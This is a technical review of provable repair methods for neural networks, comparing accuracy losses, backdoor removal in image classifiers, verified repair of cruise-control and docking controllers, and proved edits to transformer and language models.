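All figures are percentage points of accuracy lost. Sotoudeh and Thakur chose which layer to repair using the same 500 or so photographs that produced the score. A loss of 1.1 points is only five or six photographs, and the 200-photograph repair lost less accuracy than the 100-photograph one, so the best-of-ten figures probably contain some luck. Fine-tuning had two attempts, after a small manual search for settings. Trying several layers and keeping the best is sensible, and takes little compute with the linear program, but a fairer test would choose the layer on one set of photographs and score it on another.

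Without any data, choosing which layer to repair would be risky. Repairing the layer that took the solver the least time lowered accuracy by between 31 and 59 points. In SqueezeNet, repairing later layers lowered accuracy less, but this doesn't hold for every network. In Sotoudeh and Thakur's digit classifier, accuracy fell 2.4 points after a repair to the middle layer and 5.9 points after a repair to the last layer. In HCAS, accuracy was 85.6% after a repair to the first layer and 70.5% after a repair to the last.

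### How similar are the similar images?

The main advantage of weight edits over patches and lookup tables is that they can improve accuracy on similar inputs, so it matters which inputs count as similar.

Tao and colleagues used APRNN to repair two large image classifiers, ResNet152 and VGG19, on 50 foggy photographs each. ResNet152 lost 1.32 points of accuracy on 50,000 ordinary photographs and gained 19 points on the same 50 pictures with different amounts of fog. VGG19 lost 0.02 points and gained 23. The repairs therefore carried over to other amounts of fog, but the test doesn't show whether they would help with new foggy photographs.

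Their repair of five rotated foggy eights raised accuracy on other foggy eights by 61 points without lowering it on clean digits, but every image in the tests for similar inputs was an eight. A repair that made the network answer "8" more often in fog would score well on those tests, and a test on clean digits would not reveal the problem. The 100-digit fog repair is better evidence because its 9,000 test images include all ten digits.

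### New violations that an average hides

Accuracy is an average even when it is measured fairly, so a repair can keep it high while breaking a specification that the network used to satisfy. Researchers have tried to count such violations directly in aircraft networks.

Sotoudeh and Thakur's repair of ten slices of the ACAS Xu network N2,9 caused no violations among 5,466 sampled inputs that had been correct. Fine-tuning broke 650 of them and increased the violations in its own training sample from three to 181. In Fu and Li's HCAS test, by contrast, decoupled repair of the last layer broke the mirror-image rule, which covers intruders on the other side, in up to 66% of regions. One likely reason for the difference is that Sotoudeh and Thakur seem to have tested only inputs that the repaired specification covers, while Fu and Li tested inputs outside it.

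Accuracy was a poor guide to these violations. When decoupled repair edited the first layer of HCAS to fix 10 faulty regions, accuracy fell to 89.6% and 4% of the mirror-image regions broke. When it was given all 87 faulty regions, accuracy fell to 85.6%, but none of the mirror-image regions broke.

In the largest count, Tao and colleagues used APRNN to repair N2,9 in 24 small boxes that contained violations of its five specifications, then sampled inputs outside those boxes. The repair removed all 169,625 sampled violations, but 0.60% of the 283,772,487 sampled inputs that had satisfied the specifications now violated them. That is about 1.7 million new violations, ten times the number removed. Tao and colleagues do not say whether they sampled both groups equally densely, so the true ratio could differ, and the count leaves out the violations removed inside the boxes. Decoupled repair introduced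 violations at a slightly lower rate, 0.45%, but removed only 92.6% of the existing ones.

This measure still counts only violations of the five specifications. If a repair replaced a sensible turn with a worse one that no specification forbids, the change would not affect the count.

### Repairs of a whole specification

The repairs with the strongest guarantees have the least evidence about accuracy. Tao and colleagues repaired N2,9 on the whole input sets of its five specifications but reported neither its accuracy nor any changes in its advice. Ma and colleagues reported no accuracy for their 36 ACAS Xu repairs with ProRepair because the training and test data are not public. They instead reported how many pieces ProRepair had to cut each input set into, which measures the effort of the proof and not the quality of the network.

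Even when data are missing, anyone who has the original and repaired networks can sample inputs, run both networks on them and count how often their advice differs. Bauer-Marquart and colleagues did this for SpecRepair, which is how they found the repair with only 14.5% agreement. A proof that a repaired network meets its whole specification does not rule out agreement that low.

### Why researchers disagree about the same method

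Two teams used APRNN to make a three-layer digit classifier robust when up to 16 pixels could vary. Tao and colleagues, who developed APRNN, never saw accuracy fall by more than half a point. Ma and colleagues, who were comparing APRNN with their own method, saw losses of up to 20.1 points with 16 pixels, and two of their 20 attempts failed. The teams may have chosen different images, pixels or layers to edit.

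The same question applies to many of the baselines. Tao and colleagues rewrote decoupled repair, and their version ran faster than the original, but they had to decide which layer it would edit. Fu and Li used a general tool to find region corners for decoupled repair because its published code did not include one.

How much accuracy a repaired network keeps depends at least as much on the network and the fault as on the team that repairs it. Ma and colleagues planted backdoors in image classifiers using several kinds of trigger, including BadNets, which stamps a small patch on the image, and Blend, which lays a faint pattern over the whole image. They then repaired each network using 50 poisoned images.

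| Data and trigger | Network | Accuracy before | Decoupled layers | APRNN | ProRepair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, BadNets | ResNet18 | 93.6% | 92.4% | 92.9% | 90.5% |
| CIFAR-10, Blend | ResNet18 | 94.8% | 80.7% | 77.1% | 90.4% |
| Traffic signs, Blend | ResNet18 | 98.5% | 62.0% | 58.5% | 97.2% |
| Traffic signs, Blend | VGG11 | 97.6% | 8.4% | 5.4% | 96.7% |

All three methods satisfied the whole list in each of these cases. APRNN lost 0.7 points of accuracy in one case and 92 in another. ProRepair was the worst of the three in the first row, but its results varied much less, and its average loss over 24 such tests was just under two points.

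The result of a comparison can also depend on how the competing method is tuned. Sotoudeh and Thakur fine-tuned their digit classifier on points from 100 lines between clean and foggy digits. With a learning rate of 0.05, which scales each training step, the classifier lost 31.4 percentage points of accuracy on clean digits. With a rate of 0.01, it lost 3.2 and gained 60.0 on foggy ones. Decoupled repair of the last layer lost 5.9 and gained 46.0, so fine-tuning at the lower rate beat it on both measures. Decoupled repair of the middle layer lost the least, 2.4, and gained 42.9. Sotoudeh and Thakur stress how badly fine-tuning can go, which is fair, because someone without test data would not know which learning rate to pick. Unlike fine-tuning, their repairs also come with a proof that covers every point on the lines.

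The contents of the repair list can matter as much as its length. Fu and Li also fine-tuned a digit classifier with a learning rate of 0.01, and it lost 16.1 points of accuracy after 100 repairs, compared with 3.2 for Sotoudeh and Thakur's. The two studies used different networks and different kinds of repair lists. Fu and Li fine-tuned on the faulty digits, while Sotoudeh and Thakur's list had thousands of inputs, including clean digits that the network already got right.

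### Repair without a proof

Most methods for fixing networks offer no guarantee. *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 16 methods on five image classifiers. The study began with 36 methods and left out 20, mostly because the researchers could not reproduce or adapt them. The 16 include two methods that solve constraints, REASSURE and 3M-DNN (from *Minimal Multi-Layer Modifications of Deep Neural Networks*), but not decoupled repair, APRNN or SpecRepair.

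You et al. avoided the overlap in Fu and Li's digit test by using half of each original test set for repair and scoring the results on the other half. They picked the best version of each repaired network using separate validation images, and ran everything three times.

| Kind of method | Change in accuracy | Wrong test images corrected | Test images newly broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain or fine-tune the whole network (6 methods) | +0.17% | 14.82% | 1.94% |
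| Change chosen layers (2 methods) | −0.50% | 5.99% | 0.94% |
| Change chosen units (8 methods) | −1.01% | 7.32% | 1.72% |

These averages appear to leave out the worst outcomes. You and colleagues label a network "corrupted" if its accuracy falls by more than 10%, and give no scores for the five cases where that happened, all after whole-network training. Only 11 of the 63 combinations of method and network that have scores corrected more than 5% of the faults without losing accuracy.

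Methods that changed the network more tended to correct more errors but also introduce more. Editable Training, which trains a network so that later edits are easier, corrected 36.5% of the faults but introduced new errors on 12.4% of the images. GenMuNN introduced almost no errors but also corrected very few. Larger networks were also harder to repair. Apricot, which adjusts weights by comparing the network with copies trained on parts of the data, corrected over 70% of a small digit classifier's errors but reduced a large ImageNet classifier's accuracy by more than 10%.

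You et al. also measured two side effects that papers on provable repair mostly ignore. One is robustness to adversarial attacks. HUDD, which retrains on groups of similar failures, made every network easier to attack, while Apricot cut the success rate of attacks on the digit classifier by about 70%. REASSURE raised that rate by about 10% and caused new errors on 0.14% of the test digits. It could not run on three of the five networks because it needs at least three consecutive fully connected layers.

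Repair can also affect fairness, which You and colleagues measured as the gap in error rates between groups of people or images. Most methods changed the gap little, but 3M-DNN widened it by 44% on a face classifier. They attribute this to the method's focus on fixing a few particular inputs.

They found that combining the old and new networks, for example by averaging their confidence scores, reduces these side effects. However, the proof for a provable repair would no longer hold for the combined network. At the worst corner of the toy network, the original output is 3 and a repaired one is 2, so the average is 2.5, which breaks the specification again.

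Ma and colleagues compared ProRepair with two methods that have no guarantee, and gave both an extra 1% of the training data. I-REPAIR, which finds influential weights and retrains only those, lowered accuracy by about six points on average, and on several Blend backdoors it corrected none of the 50 listed images. SEAM usually corrected more of the listed images but could sharply reduce accuracy, in one classifier from 75.5% to 8.1%.

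The results for I-REPAIR also show how much a verdict on accuracy depends on the comparison. Ma et al. report that it preserved accuracy best among the rival methods. You et al. single it out for severe accuracy losses on four of their five data sets, although it never crossed their 10% threshold. The two studies used different faults and different competing methods.

### When a small loss is likely

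A developer can realistically repair a ReLU network on up to about a hundred inputs and lose three percentage points of accuracy or less, provided they can try the repair at several layers and compare the results on held-out data. APRNN stayed within that limit on the foggy digits and on both large image classifiers. When it repaired networks with GELU or Hardswish units, the loss exceeded three points with as few as ten inputs.

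The backdoor results suggest that accuracy after repair also depends on whether the early layers separate the faulty inputs from the class they are mistaken for. APRNN edits only the last few layers, so the features that reach them stay the same. If a trigger gives a poisoned stop sign nearly the same features as the attacker's target class, the last layers can separate the two only by bending the boundary between classes, which also changes the labels of ordinary images near that boundary. Ma and colleagues plotted the features of one such network after repair with APRNN. The features had not moved, but the regions that the last layers assigned to different classes had merged, and accuracy had fallen by almost 40 points. ProRepair instead retrained the early layers to change the poisoned images' features, and accuracy fell by 1.5 points.

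This would also explain why one method gives such different results on fog and backdoors. A foggy photograph presumably still has some features of its true class, so a small change to the last layers may be enough. Before repairing anything, a developer could check whether the features of the misclassified inputs are closer to those of the correct class or the wrongly predicted one. If they are closer to the wrong class, editing the last layers is likely to reduce accuracy a lot, and the early layers are the better place to start.

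## Can a controller that fails over many steps be repaired?

The repairs described so far correct an output that is wrong on a known input. When a network steers a car or a spacecraft, the output that caused a crash may have come many steps before it, and by the last step every available action may lead to a crash.

Adaptive cruise control shows this with simple arithmetic. In the version used in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, the controller sets the car's acceleration every 0.1 seconds and must not hit the car ahead, which drives at a constant speed. It can brake at up to 100 metres per second squared, about ten times what a road car can manage, so all the distances are short. Suppose the gap is 9 metres and the car is closing at 40 metres per second:

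| Time | Never brakes | Brakes fully after 0.1 seconds | Brakes fully at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 9 m, closing at 40 m/s | 9 m, closing at 40 m/s | 9 m, closing at 40 m/s |
| 0.1 s | 5 m, 40 m/s | 5 m, 40 m/s | 5.5 m, 30 m/s |
| 0.2 s | 1 m, 40 m/s | 1.5 m, 30 m/s | 3 m, 20 m/s |
| 0.3 s | collision | collision | 1.5 m, 10 m/s |
| 0.4 s | | | 1 m, 0 m/s |

Braking at 5 metres is too late to prevent the collision, because stopping from 40 metres per second takes 8 metres. Someone who checks only the next step would miss this, since the cars are still 1.5 metres apart afterwards. The losing set contains the states from which no sequence of actions can prevent a violation. If a developer knows this set, repair is a one-step problem again, since the controller only has to avoid actions that lead into it. Cruise control has a formula for the losing set, but most systems don't, and for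 sufficiently general systems no algorithm can always compute it.

### Following every possible path

Closed-loop reachability analysis bounds all the paths a system can take from a box of possible starting states, meaning a range for each quantity such as distance and speed. It calculates a box guaranteed to contain every state one control step later, then repeats this from the new box. It also bounds the states between steps. If none of these sets contains an unsafe state, the controller is safe for that many steps. If a new box also lies inside an earlier one, the system can never leave the sets already computed, so the proof covers all future time.

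Unlike a complete verifier's counterexample, a failed analysis does not prove that a collision can happen, because the boxes usually contain states that never occur. Suppose the car can be 3 metres away and closing at 10 metres per second, or 12 metres away and closing at 40. It can stop in time from both states, but any box that contains both also contains the state 3 metres away and closing at 40, from which it cannot stop in time. The error from including such extra states can grow with every step.

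### Searching backwards for the mistake

In *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, Kresse and colleagues tested a repair method called ReachECO on controllers that are trained by gradient descent but run as circuits of small lookup tables. Such a controller sorts each sensor reading into one of a limited number of intervals, which divides the possible states into finitely many cells. The controller takes the same action everywhere in a cell, so the analysis can use the exact action instead of an estimate of a network's output.

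ReachECO repairs a controller like this:

1. Run the reachability analysis forwards, cutting boxes at the cell borders so that each box has one action. Stop when a box fails, which means that it can reach an unsafe state or a state already known to be losing.
2. Look for a different action that is safe for the failing box.
3. If there is none, go back one step to the box that led there. Look for an action after which the controller can stay safe for one step more than before, whichever of the resulting boxes the system lands in. Keep going back until the search succeeds or reaches the start.
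4. Record all the safe continuations found, as a constraint on the controller.
5. Use a constraint solver to choose one action per cell that satisfies all the constraints together, staying close to the original controller.
6. Resume the forward analysis from the earliest step that the change affects.

For the car that never brakes, the analysis first fails at 1 metre, where no action helps. At 5 metres, even two steps of full braking end in a collision. At 9 metres, full braking keeps the car safe for the three steps required, so the repair changes the action there.

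Step 5 needs a solver because two failures may require different actions in the same cell. When that happens, ReachECO moves the conflicting constraints back a step and tries again. If the conflict involves only constraints that already begin at the starting states, ReachECO stops and reports "unknown".

ReachECO can also record a box as losing when every available action leads to states already known to be losing, so that later searches don't explore the same losing states again. With starting distances of up to 30 metres, this reduced the average time for repair and verification from 163 seconds to 29 seconds. Supplying the exact losing set reduced the time to 3 seconds.

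The finished repair is a small circuit that checks whether the current reading falls in a repaired cell. If it does, the circuit looks up a stored correction and adds it to the output. Otherwise, it adds exactly zero. REASSURE's patches, by contrast, also alter a thin strip around each repaired region.

### What the guarantees cover

Kresse and colleagues prove that ReachECO is sound, meaning that any controller it returns is safe from all the specified starting states, either for the number of steps checked or for all time. The proof assumes that the calculated boxes contain every possible state.

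ReachECO also always terminates, which nobody has proved for retraining loops on ordinary networks. There are finitely many possible controllers because there are finitely many cells and actions, and each repair adds a constraint that the controller that just failed violates. ReachECO sometimes discards older constraints to resolve a conflict, but it never discards those that begin at the starting states, so it can't cycle forever.

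ReachECO is guaranteed to find a safe controller if one with the same cells passes the box-based safety checks, the search covers every action, and the solver never misses a solution. In practice, searching every action takes too long. The cruise control experiments searched only 11 actions, or full braking alone, so an "unknown" result would not have shown that no safe controller exists.

### Cars and spacecraft

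Repair improved the reward wherever the original controller had been breaking the rules in simulation:

| Controller | Unsafe runs before repair | Change made by the repair | Reward before | Reward after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, average of five | 24.6% | 8.2% of states | 2,434 | 3,861 |
| Docking, first | 0% | 5 cells | 3.07 | 3.07 |
| Docking, second | 0% | none | 2.99 | 2.99 |
| Docking, third | 24.1% | 3,309 cells | 3.00 | 3.06 |

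The cruise control reward includes a penalty of 2,000 for a crash, so most of the gain probably comes from removing crashes. All five repaired controllers are proved safe for all time. These figures come from repairs that used the exact losing set.

Retraining with the same information also produced controllers that were proved safe. Kresse and colleagues labelled the failing states with full braking, mixed in 100,000 safe examples, and alternated training with verification. Retraining took 25 seconds on average, against 2 for ReachECO, and it changed the controller's output in 97% of states. Without the losing set, ReachECO repaired all five controllers in about 19 seconds each, although it was set to try full braking, which is a strong hint in this problem. Fine-tuning with a reward for keeping a safe distance did not eliminate collisions in any of five runs.

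The docking task is much longer, and the analysis had to follow more than 850 one-second steps. A spacecraft must approach a dock while keeping its speed under a limit that falls from about 0.4 metres per second at 100 metres to 0.2 at the dock. *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (2024) had found that even small networks learn to dock easily, but large ones still break the safety rule. In *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers* (2024), reachability analysis produced no formal guarantee for a docking controller. ReachECO did produce proofs, in 15 to 65 minutes per controller, and the finite cells probably explain much of the difference.

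The proofs cover only the specified starting region. The second docking controller needed no repair, yet it broke the speed limit in 4.4% of simulated runs that started on a circle 130 metres from the dock. A repair can also need a large circuit even when it changes little of the controller's behaviour. The third controller's repair affected less than 0.001% of its cells but added about 6,400 lookup tables, roughly three times as many as the controller's two main layers use.

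In the last test, a car had to drive around two obstacles. The original controller had no collisions in 1,000 simulated runs, but the analysis could not prove it safe beyond the third step. ReachECO changed 39 cells in 42 seconds, and the repaired controller passed. The simulated runs almost never visited some of those cells. These cells may have held rare faults that sampling missed, or the boxes may have been too loose, in which case ReachECO changed actions that were already fine.

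All three systems have only two to four state quantities. Kresse and colleagues name higher-dimensional systems as the most important challenge still ahead.

### Replacing many steps with one

In the cruise control table, the mistake is visible as soon as it happens if we track the margin, which is the gap minus the stopping distance. With immediate braking, the margin is 1 metre in every row. Without braking, it falls from 1 to −3 metres in the first step.

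The margin is an example of a barrier function, which in its simplest form is positive at every starting state and zero or negative at every unsafe one. If no single step can take the system from a positive value to zero or below, the system never becomes unsafe. A Lyapunov function proves that the system settles at a target state. It is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and falls with every step, much as friction drains the energy of a swinging pendulum.

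A verifier then has to check only one step from each state. Finding the function is the hard part, and usually means training a second network, often together with the controller. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes the standard method, a counterexample loop in which the verifier searches for states that violate one of the conditions the function must satisfy.

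A counterexample in this loop may come from a fault in the Lyapunov function rather than in the controller. *Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a system that has been proved to settle from every starting point. A half-trained Lyapunov function for this system still broke the conditions in 10 of its 16 linear regions.

### Training a controller and its proof together

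Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026), in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, train both networks in stages:

1. Train the controller to imitate a classical linear controller.
2. Train the Lyapunov function to suit that controller, using a gradient attack to find states where its value fails to fall.
3. Train both together against the same attack.
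4. Divide the region into cells and use a solver to check each one. If any cell fails, add the states that the solver returns to the training data and go back to step 3.

They tried several designs for the Lyapunov function. PLNet keeps it between two quadratic curves whatever its weights are, so it is automatically positive away from the target and only the falling condition needs checking. These are the results for balancing a pendulum, with five runs of each design and a limit of 15 minutes per run:

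| Lyapunov function | Runs that ended in a proof | Average rounds | Average certified area | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ReLU network | 5 | 5.4 | 40 | 243 s |
| Convex network plus a quadratic term | 4 | 5.3 | 34 | 359 s |
| PLNet | 5 | 1 | 132 | 259 s |
| Quadratic formula, no network | 5 | 1 | 60 | 159 s |

The certified area is the set of starting states from which the proof guarantees that the pendulum approaches its target. PLNet had the largest certified area on this task. In a second task, steering a vehicle along a circular path, the quadratic formula had more than twice PLNet's area once the researchers extended the checks beyond the training region.

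The solver replaces the system's nonlinear equations with linear bounds, so a cell can fail the check even when the controller works there. The check also leaves out a small neighbourhood of the target, where the required decrease shrinks to zero, so the proof shows that the pendulum gets close to its target but not that it settles exactly there.

### What makes these loops end in a proof

No theorem guarantees that such a loop will finish, so much depends on how the training is designed. Ledesma Martin and Pauli begin with a classical controller because training both networks from random weights often fails. Building some conditions into the network, as PLNet does, leaves fewer conditions that can fail verification.

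Counterexamples also become harder to find as the Lyapunov function improves. Yarbrough and colleagues measured this on a two-joint robot arm with a fixed neural network controller. Early in training, the verifier α,β-CROWN found a counterexample in 2.6 seconds. Near the end, when only one linear region still contained a violation, it needed 3,160 seconds. Hyperlyve found that violation in 13 seconds by listing the Lyapunov network's linear regions and checking each separately. The network is linear inside each region, so the only nonlinearity left comes from the system's dynamics.

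Checking every region also supplies more training data per round. For the Lorenz system, a standard model from chaos theory, one early check returned 221 counterexamples in 12 seconds. Yarbrough and colleagues trained a Lyapunov function for this system and proved it valid in 43 seconds, and did the same for the robot arm in 53 minutes. But they keep the controller fixed. If that controller is unstable, no valid function exists, and the loop would run until someone stopped it.

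Even a network without counterexamples can be very slow to verify. In *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2024) therefore train on the verifier's bounds over small boxes of states, and split a box whenever its bound is too loose. Their hardest test was a simulated drone that moves in a vertical plane and has to estimate its state from sensor readings. A controller from an earlier counterexample loop took 8.9 hours to verify. The new one took 0.8 hours and had a certified region 164 times larger. When training ended, 6% of the boxes were still unproved, so the proof required a final run of α,β-CROWN, which examined 2.7 billion pieces.

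That region is still only about 0.1% of the set of states that Shi and colleagues wanted to cover. This sounds worse than it is, because the problem has eight dimensions, and a box spanning 43% of the range in each would have the same share of the volume. But shrinking the region also makes the conditions easier to satisfy, so without a penalty for this, training could succeed by certifying almost nothing.

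These studies measure success by the size of the certified region and the time to a proof, not by how well the controller does its original job. Someone who already has a good controller would want to change it as little as possible. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this for systems already in use, where a new obstacle can invalidate an existing barrier function. The method first repairs the function only around the new unsafe area, then adjusts the controller there if necessary, and retrains that part only as a last resort.

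## How far does provable repair reach towards large models?

Language models have billions of parameters, and complete verification is still far from that scale. In 2017, Reluplex could check networks with 300 ReLU units. One of the largest networks a complete verifier has handled since is an image classifier with 51.9 million parameters, which Tao and Thakur used to test PREPARED. A branch-and-bound verifier proved this classifier robust on 20.46% of test images when each pixel could change by up to 1/255 of its range. The classifier labels only 28.85% of the test images correctly, so the verifier succeeded on about 71% of the correctly labeled images.

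That network is a favourable case because its developers had trained it with a method meant to produce provable robustness. Even a small language model like Llama-3.2-1B has roughly 20 times as many parameters, and Qwen3-1.7B has about 33 times as many.

A verifier's work depends mostly on how many units can switch and how large the input set is, so parameter counts are only a rough guide to it. Transformers, the networks used for language, add another difficulty. Their attention layers mix information between tokens (words or parts of words) using softmax, which involves exponentials and division, so solvers built for networks with straight pieces can't represent it exactly.

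In *Certified Mechanistic Edits*, Uddin, Mazumder and Mridha (2026) replaced softmax with a simple on/off gate to see how far exact proofs could reach. They gave their solver 300 seconds to prove that one property of a tiny transformer held for every possible token sequence, with or without a little noise in the embeddings.

| Embedding width | Attention heads | Tokens | Without noise | Noise up to 0.005 |
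|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 6 | proved in 40 s | proved in 230 s |
| 8 | 1 | 8 | inconclusive | inconclusive |
| 12 | 1 | 6 | proved in 31 s | timeout |
| 16 | 1 | 6 | proved in 120 s | timeout |
| 16 | 2 | 8 | timeout | timeout |

BERT, an older language model that researchers often use to classify text, has an embedding width of 768.

### Editing only the last layer

A repair that covers only a finite list of inputs can avoid most of this difficulty. The developer runs the frozen layers once on each input, whatever operations they contain, and the solver handles only the layer being edited. *Provable Repair of Vision Transformers* (Nawas, Tao and Thakur, 2024) introduces PRoViT, a method that uses this approach to repair the last layer of large image classifiers.

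Repairing the last layer is again a linear program, but a large one. In a classifier with 1,000 labels and 768 values entering the last layer, that layer has 769,000 weights and biases, and each image on the repair list adds 999 constraints. PRoViT changes only the weights of labels that occur on the list. The scores of all other labels then stay fixed, so a single constraint per image can require the correct label's score to exceed the highest of them. With 700 images from 14 labels, this leaves about 10,800 unknowns. The solver took 261 seconds, compared with 28,115 seconds for the full program.

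PRoViT repaired up to 10,000 images at once. The linear program alone lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by at most 0.05 percentage points and raised it on images similar to the repaired ones by 31 to 45 points. Briefly fine-tuning the last layer before running the linear program lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by up to 0.74 points and raised it on the similar images by 37 to 50 points.

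The 10,000 images came from only 100 photographs, each altered with four kinds of weather effect at five strengths and five rotations. The generalisation test used other photographs, which makes it fairer than most in this field. But these all had labels from the repair list, and Nawas and colleagues did not test bad-weather photographs of other objects, so their test has the same weakness as APRNN's tests on foggy eights.

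Nawas and colleagues' baseline, fine-tuning every layer, reduced accuracy from about 77% to 0.2%, which is close to guessing. The drop is probably due more to poor settings than to a limit of fine-tuning. PRoViT did worse on older image classifiers. On ResNet152, the linear-program version reduced accuracy by 11.3 points, and the versions with fine-tuning reduced it by about 78. They leave explaining these losses to future work.

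They also count a third version as provable, which fine-tunes the last layer until the network classifies every listed image correctly. It is provable by definition, because running the network on every input in a finite list checks the whole specification. The solver helps here to find an edit with few side effects, but it adds no certainty beyond what a simple test gives.

### Small regions around an input

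PREPARED can guarantee behaviour on continuous regions of input space. Tao and Thakur gave it 50 foggy images that the 51.9-million-parameter classifier got wrong, and in 11 minutes it made the classifier provably robust in a box around each image. Accuracy fell from 28.85% to 28.16%, but the share of test images with a robustness proof fell further, from 20.46% to 16.80%. On a classifier with 17.2 million parameters, accuracy fell from 79.24% to 75.25%. In that test, each pixel could change by only half a brightness step, so the boxes contained no other 8-bit image.

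PREPARED also edits a 12-layer BERT model that labels sentences as positive or negative. The specification requires the label to stay the same when every number in the sentence's embedding changes by up to 0.0001, or 0.0005 in a second test. DeepT, an incomplete verifier for transformers, could handle 66 validation sentences at the smaller size and 26 at the larger. Before the edit, it had proved 60 and 24 of these robust, so PREPARED had to secure six more proofs in the first test and two in the second.

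After repair with PREPARED, all of them could be proved robust, and accuracy fell from 84.07% to 83.52% and 82.42%. Some of those sentences may have been robust before the repair, because DeepT can fail to prove true statements. The two rival methods, DL2 and APRNN, both left some sentences unproved, and DL2 also lost proofs that had succeeded on the original network.

*WARP* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) moved the edit from the final layer to the one before it in BERT and its smaller relative DistilBERT. The models judged either sentiment or whether one sentence follows from another. With two labels, the final layer has only 1,536 weights, which may be too few to fix many inputs without disturbing others. The layer before it has 768 × 768 weights.

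An activation function follows that layer, so WARP works in rounds:

1. Replace the activation function with its tangent at the current weights.
2. Solve for a small weight change that gives every listed input a margin of at least 1 over the wrong label, and keeps a margin of 0.3 on 200 or 800 inputs that were already right.
3. Run the real network on the repair list. If any input is still below its margin, recompute the tangent and repeat.

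WARP can change the weights in only two directions per round, which keeps the problem small. Hsu and colleagues put the number of free variables at 3,072, but their formula gives 2 × 768 = 1,536, the same number as in the final layer. So WARP gives up much of the freedom the larger layer was meant to provide, although the two directions can change between rounds.

WARP fixed every input on its lists of 47 to 108. The tangent is only an approximation, so this guarantee comes from the check in step 3. WARP also calculates how far the numbers entering the edited layer can move before the label could change. The median distance was between 0.016 and 0.305. No bound connects these distances to changes in the text. Attackers replace words, and replacing one word could move the numbers much further.

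WARP's side effects were larger than PRoViT's. Of the held-out inputs that the models had classified correctly just before the repair, the repaired models misclassified 7% to 9% in the sentiment task and 14% to 16% in the other. Fine-tuning all layers also fixed every listed input, and caused errors on 6% to 19% of the held-out inputs. WARP generalised better to new adversarial sentences, classifying 65% to 69% correctly in the sentiment task compared with 50% to 57% for fine-tuning. In the other task it classified 44% to 48% correctly, below the 50% expected from a coin toss.

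### Searching for a repair without a proof

*REPTRAN* (Ishimoto, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) repairs networks without a provable guarantee. It targets one type of error at a time, such as confusing one class with another, using 14 to 56 misclassified images. It scores each weight in the last feed-forward block by its influence on the output and on the errors, and by how strongly the connected unit responds to the misclassified images. It selects 472 weights, about 0.01% of the block, then uses an evolutionary search to try new values for them, keeping those that correct errors without breaking correct answers.

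On unseen images, RepTran corrected an average of 74.7% of the targeted errors and broke 1.5% of the correct answers. Because there are far more correct answers than targeted errors, the smaller percentage can represent more images. In one CIFAR-100 test, RepTran corrected 20 of 21 targeted errors but broke about 80 correct answers (0.9%). In the worst case, it fixed about 12 errors and broke roughly 490 correct answers. It may also have corrected some untargeted errors, which these measures leave out. Such a repair makes sense only if the targeted error is far more harmful than the others.

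Ishimoto and colleagues also ran PRoViT on the same block. The version that uses only the linear program timed out on five of nine Tiny-ImageNet tasks. The version that combines fine-tuning with the linear program corrected 5% more errors than RepTran on average and broke 20% fewer correct answers, but took 51% longer. They stress that no version of PRoViT was best on all three measures. A developer who can wait a few more minutes would do better with the combined version, which also guarantees correct answers on the listed images.

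### A proved edit in a billion-parameter model

The largest language models with a proved edit are probably Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B, which Tao and Thakur edited with ProGrad. The specification required the edited model's attributions, which are estimates of how much each token contributed to an answer, to be close to those of a larger model. It covered 100 or 200 sentences that the small model had misjudged and the larger model had judged correctly.

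ProGrad met the specification on every listed sentence in 9 to 32 minutes. Accuracy changed by less than one point for Llama and rose by about two for Qwen. But the guarantee covers only attributions, so a model that attends to the right words can still give the wrong answer.

The two fine-tuning baselines failed to meet the specification. Accuracy ended at exactly 50.92% in five of the eight runs and at 49.08%, which is 100 minus 50.92, in a sixth. Each of these six models most likely gave the same answer to every sentence, so the comparison is weak.

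| Repair | Network | What the guarantee covers | Effect on other inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRoViT, linear program (Nawas and colleagues) | large vision transformers | up to 10,000 listed images | at most 0.05 points lost |
| PREPARED (Tao and Thakur) | 12-layer BERT | tiny boxes around the embeddings of 66 or 26 sentences | 0.6 and 1.7 points lost |
| WARP (Hsu and colleagues) | BERT and DistilBERT | 47 to 108 listed inputs, and small regions around their internal values | 7% to 16% of correct answers broken |
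| RepTran (Ishimoto and colleagues) | vision transformer | nothing | 1.5% of correct answers broken on average |
| ProGrad (Tao and Thakur) | language models with 1 and 1.7 billion parameters | attributions on 100 or 200 listed sentences | from 0.9 points lost to 2.3 gained |

### Proving that an edit removed a skill

Researchers who study the inner workings of language models often try to remove a behaviour by switching off units, changing a few weights or adding a fixed vector to internal values (steering). They usually check the result on test prompts. Uddin and colleagues instead prove that, for every input in a stated region, the edit removes one skill and preserves another. The skills are simple rules, such as detecting whether a sequence contains more opening than closing quotation marks.

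The researchers switched off one head and three feed-forward units in the gated transformer, which has an embedding width of 8, two attention heads and six tokens. The solver proved that this removed the first skill for every token sequence, with embedding noise up to 0.016. The edit made the second skill more fragile, since it survived with noise up to 0.013, compared with 0.034 before. No strength of steering both removed the first skill and preserved the second.

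For an ordinary softmax transformer with two layers and a width of 64, they switched to an incomplete verifier that calculates bounds. It proved removal for noise up to 0.0091, while a gradient attack first succeeded at 0.03, so the true limit lies between the two. Changing a single token moves the embedding by at least 2.94, about 324 times the proved distance, so the proof doesn't cover even a one-word change to a prompt.

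Uddin and colleagues also prove that no finite set of tests can guarantee removal if the tester sees only the network's outputs and chooses the tests by a fixed rule. Three ReLUs are enough to show why:

f = 20·[ReLU(x − 0.5) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.55) + ReLU(x − 0.6)] − 0.5

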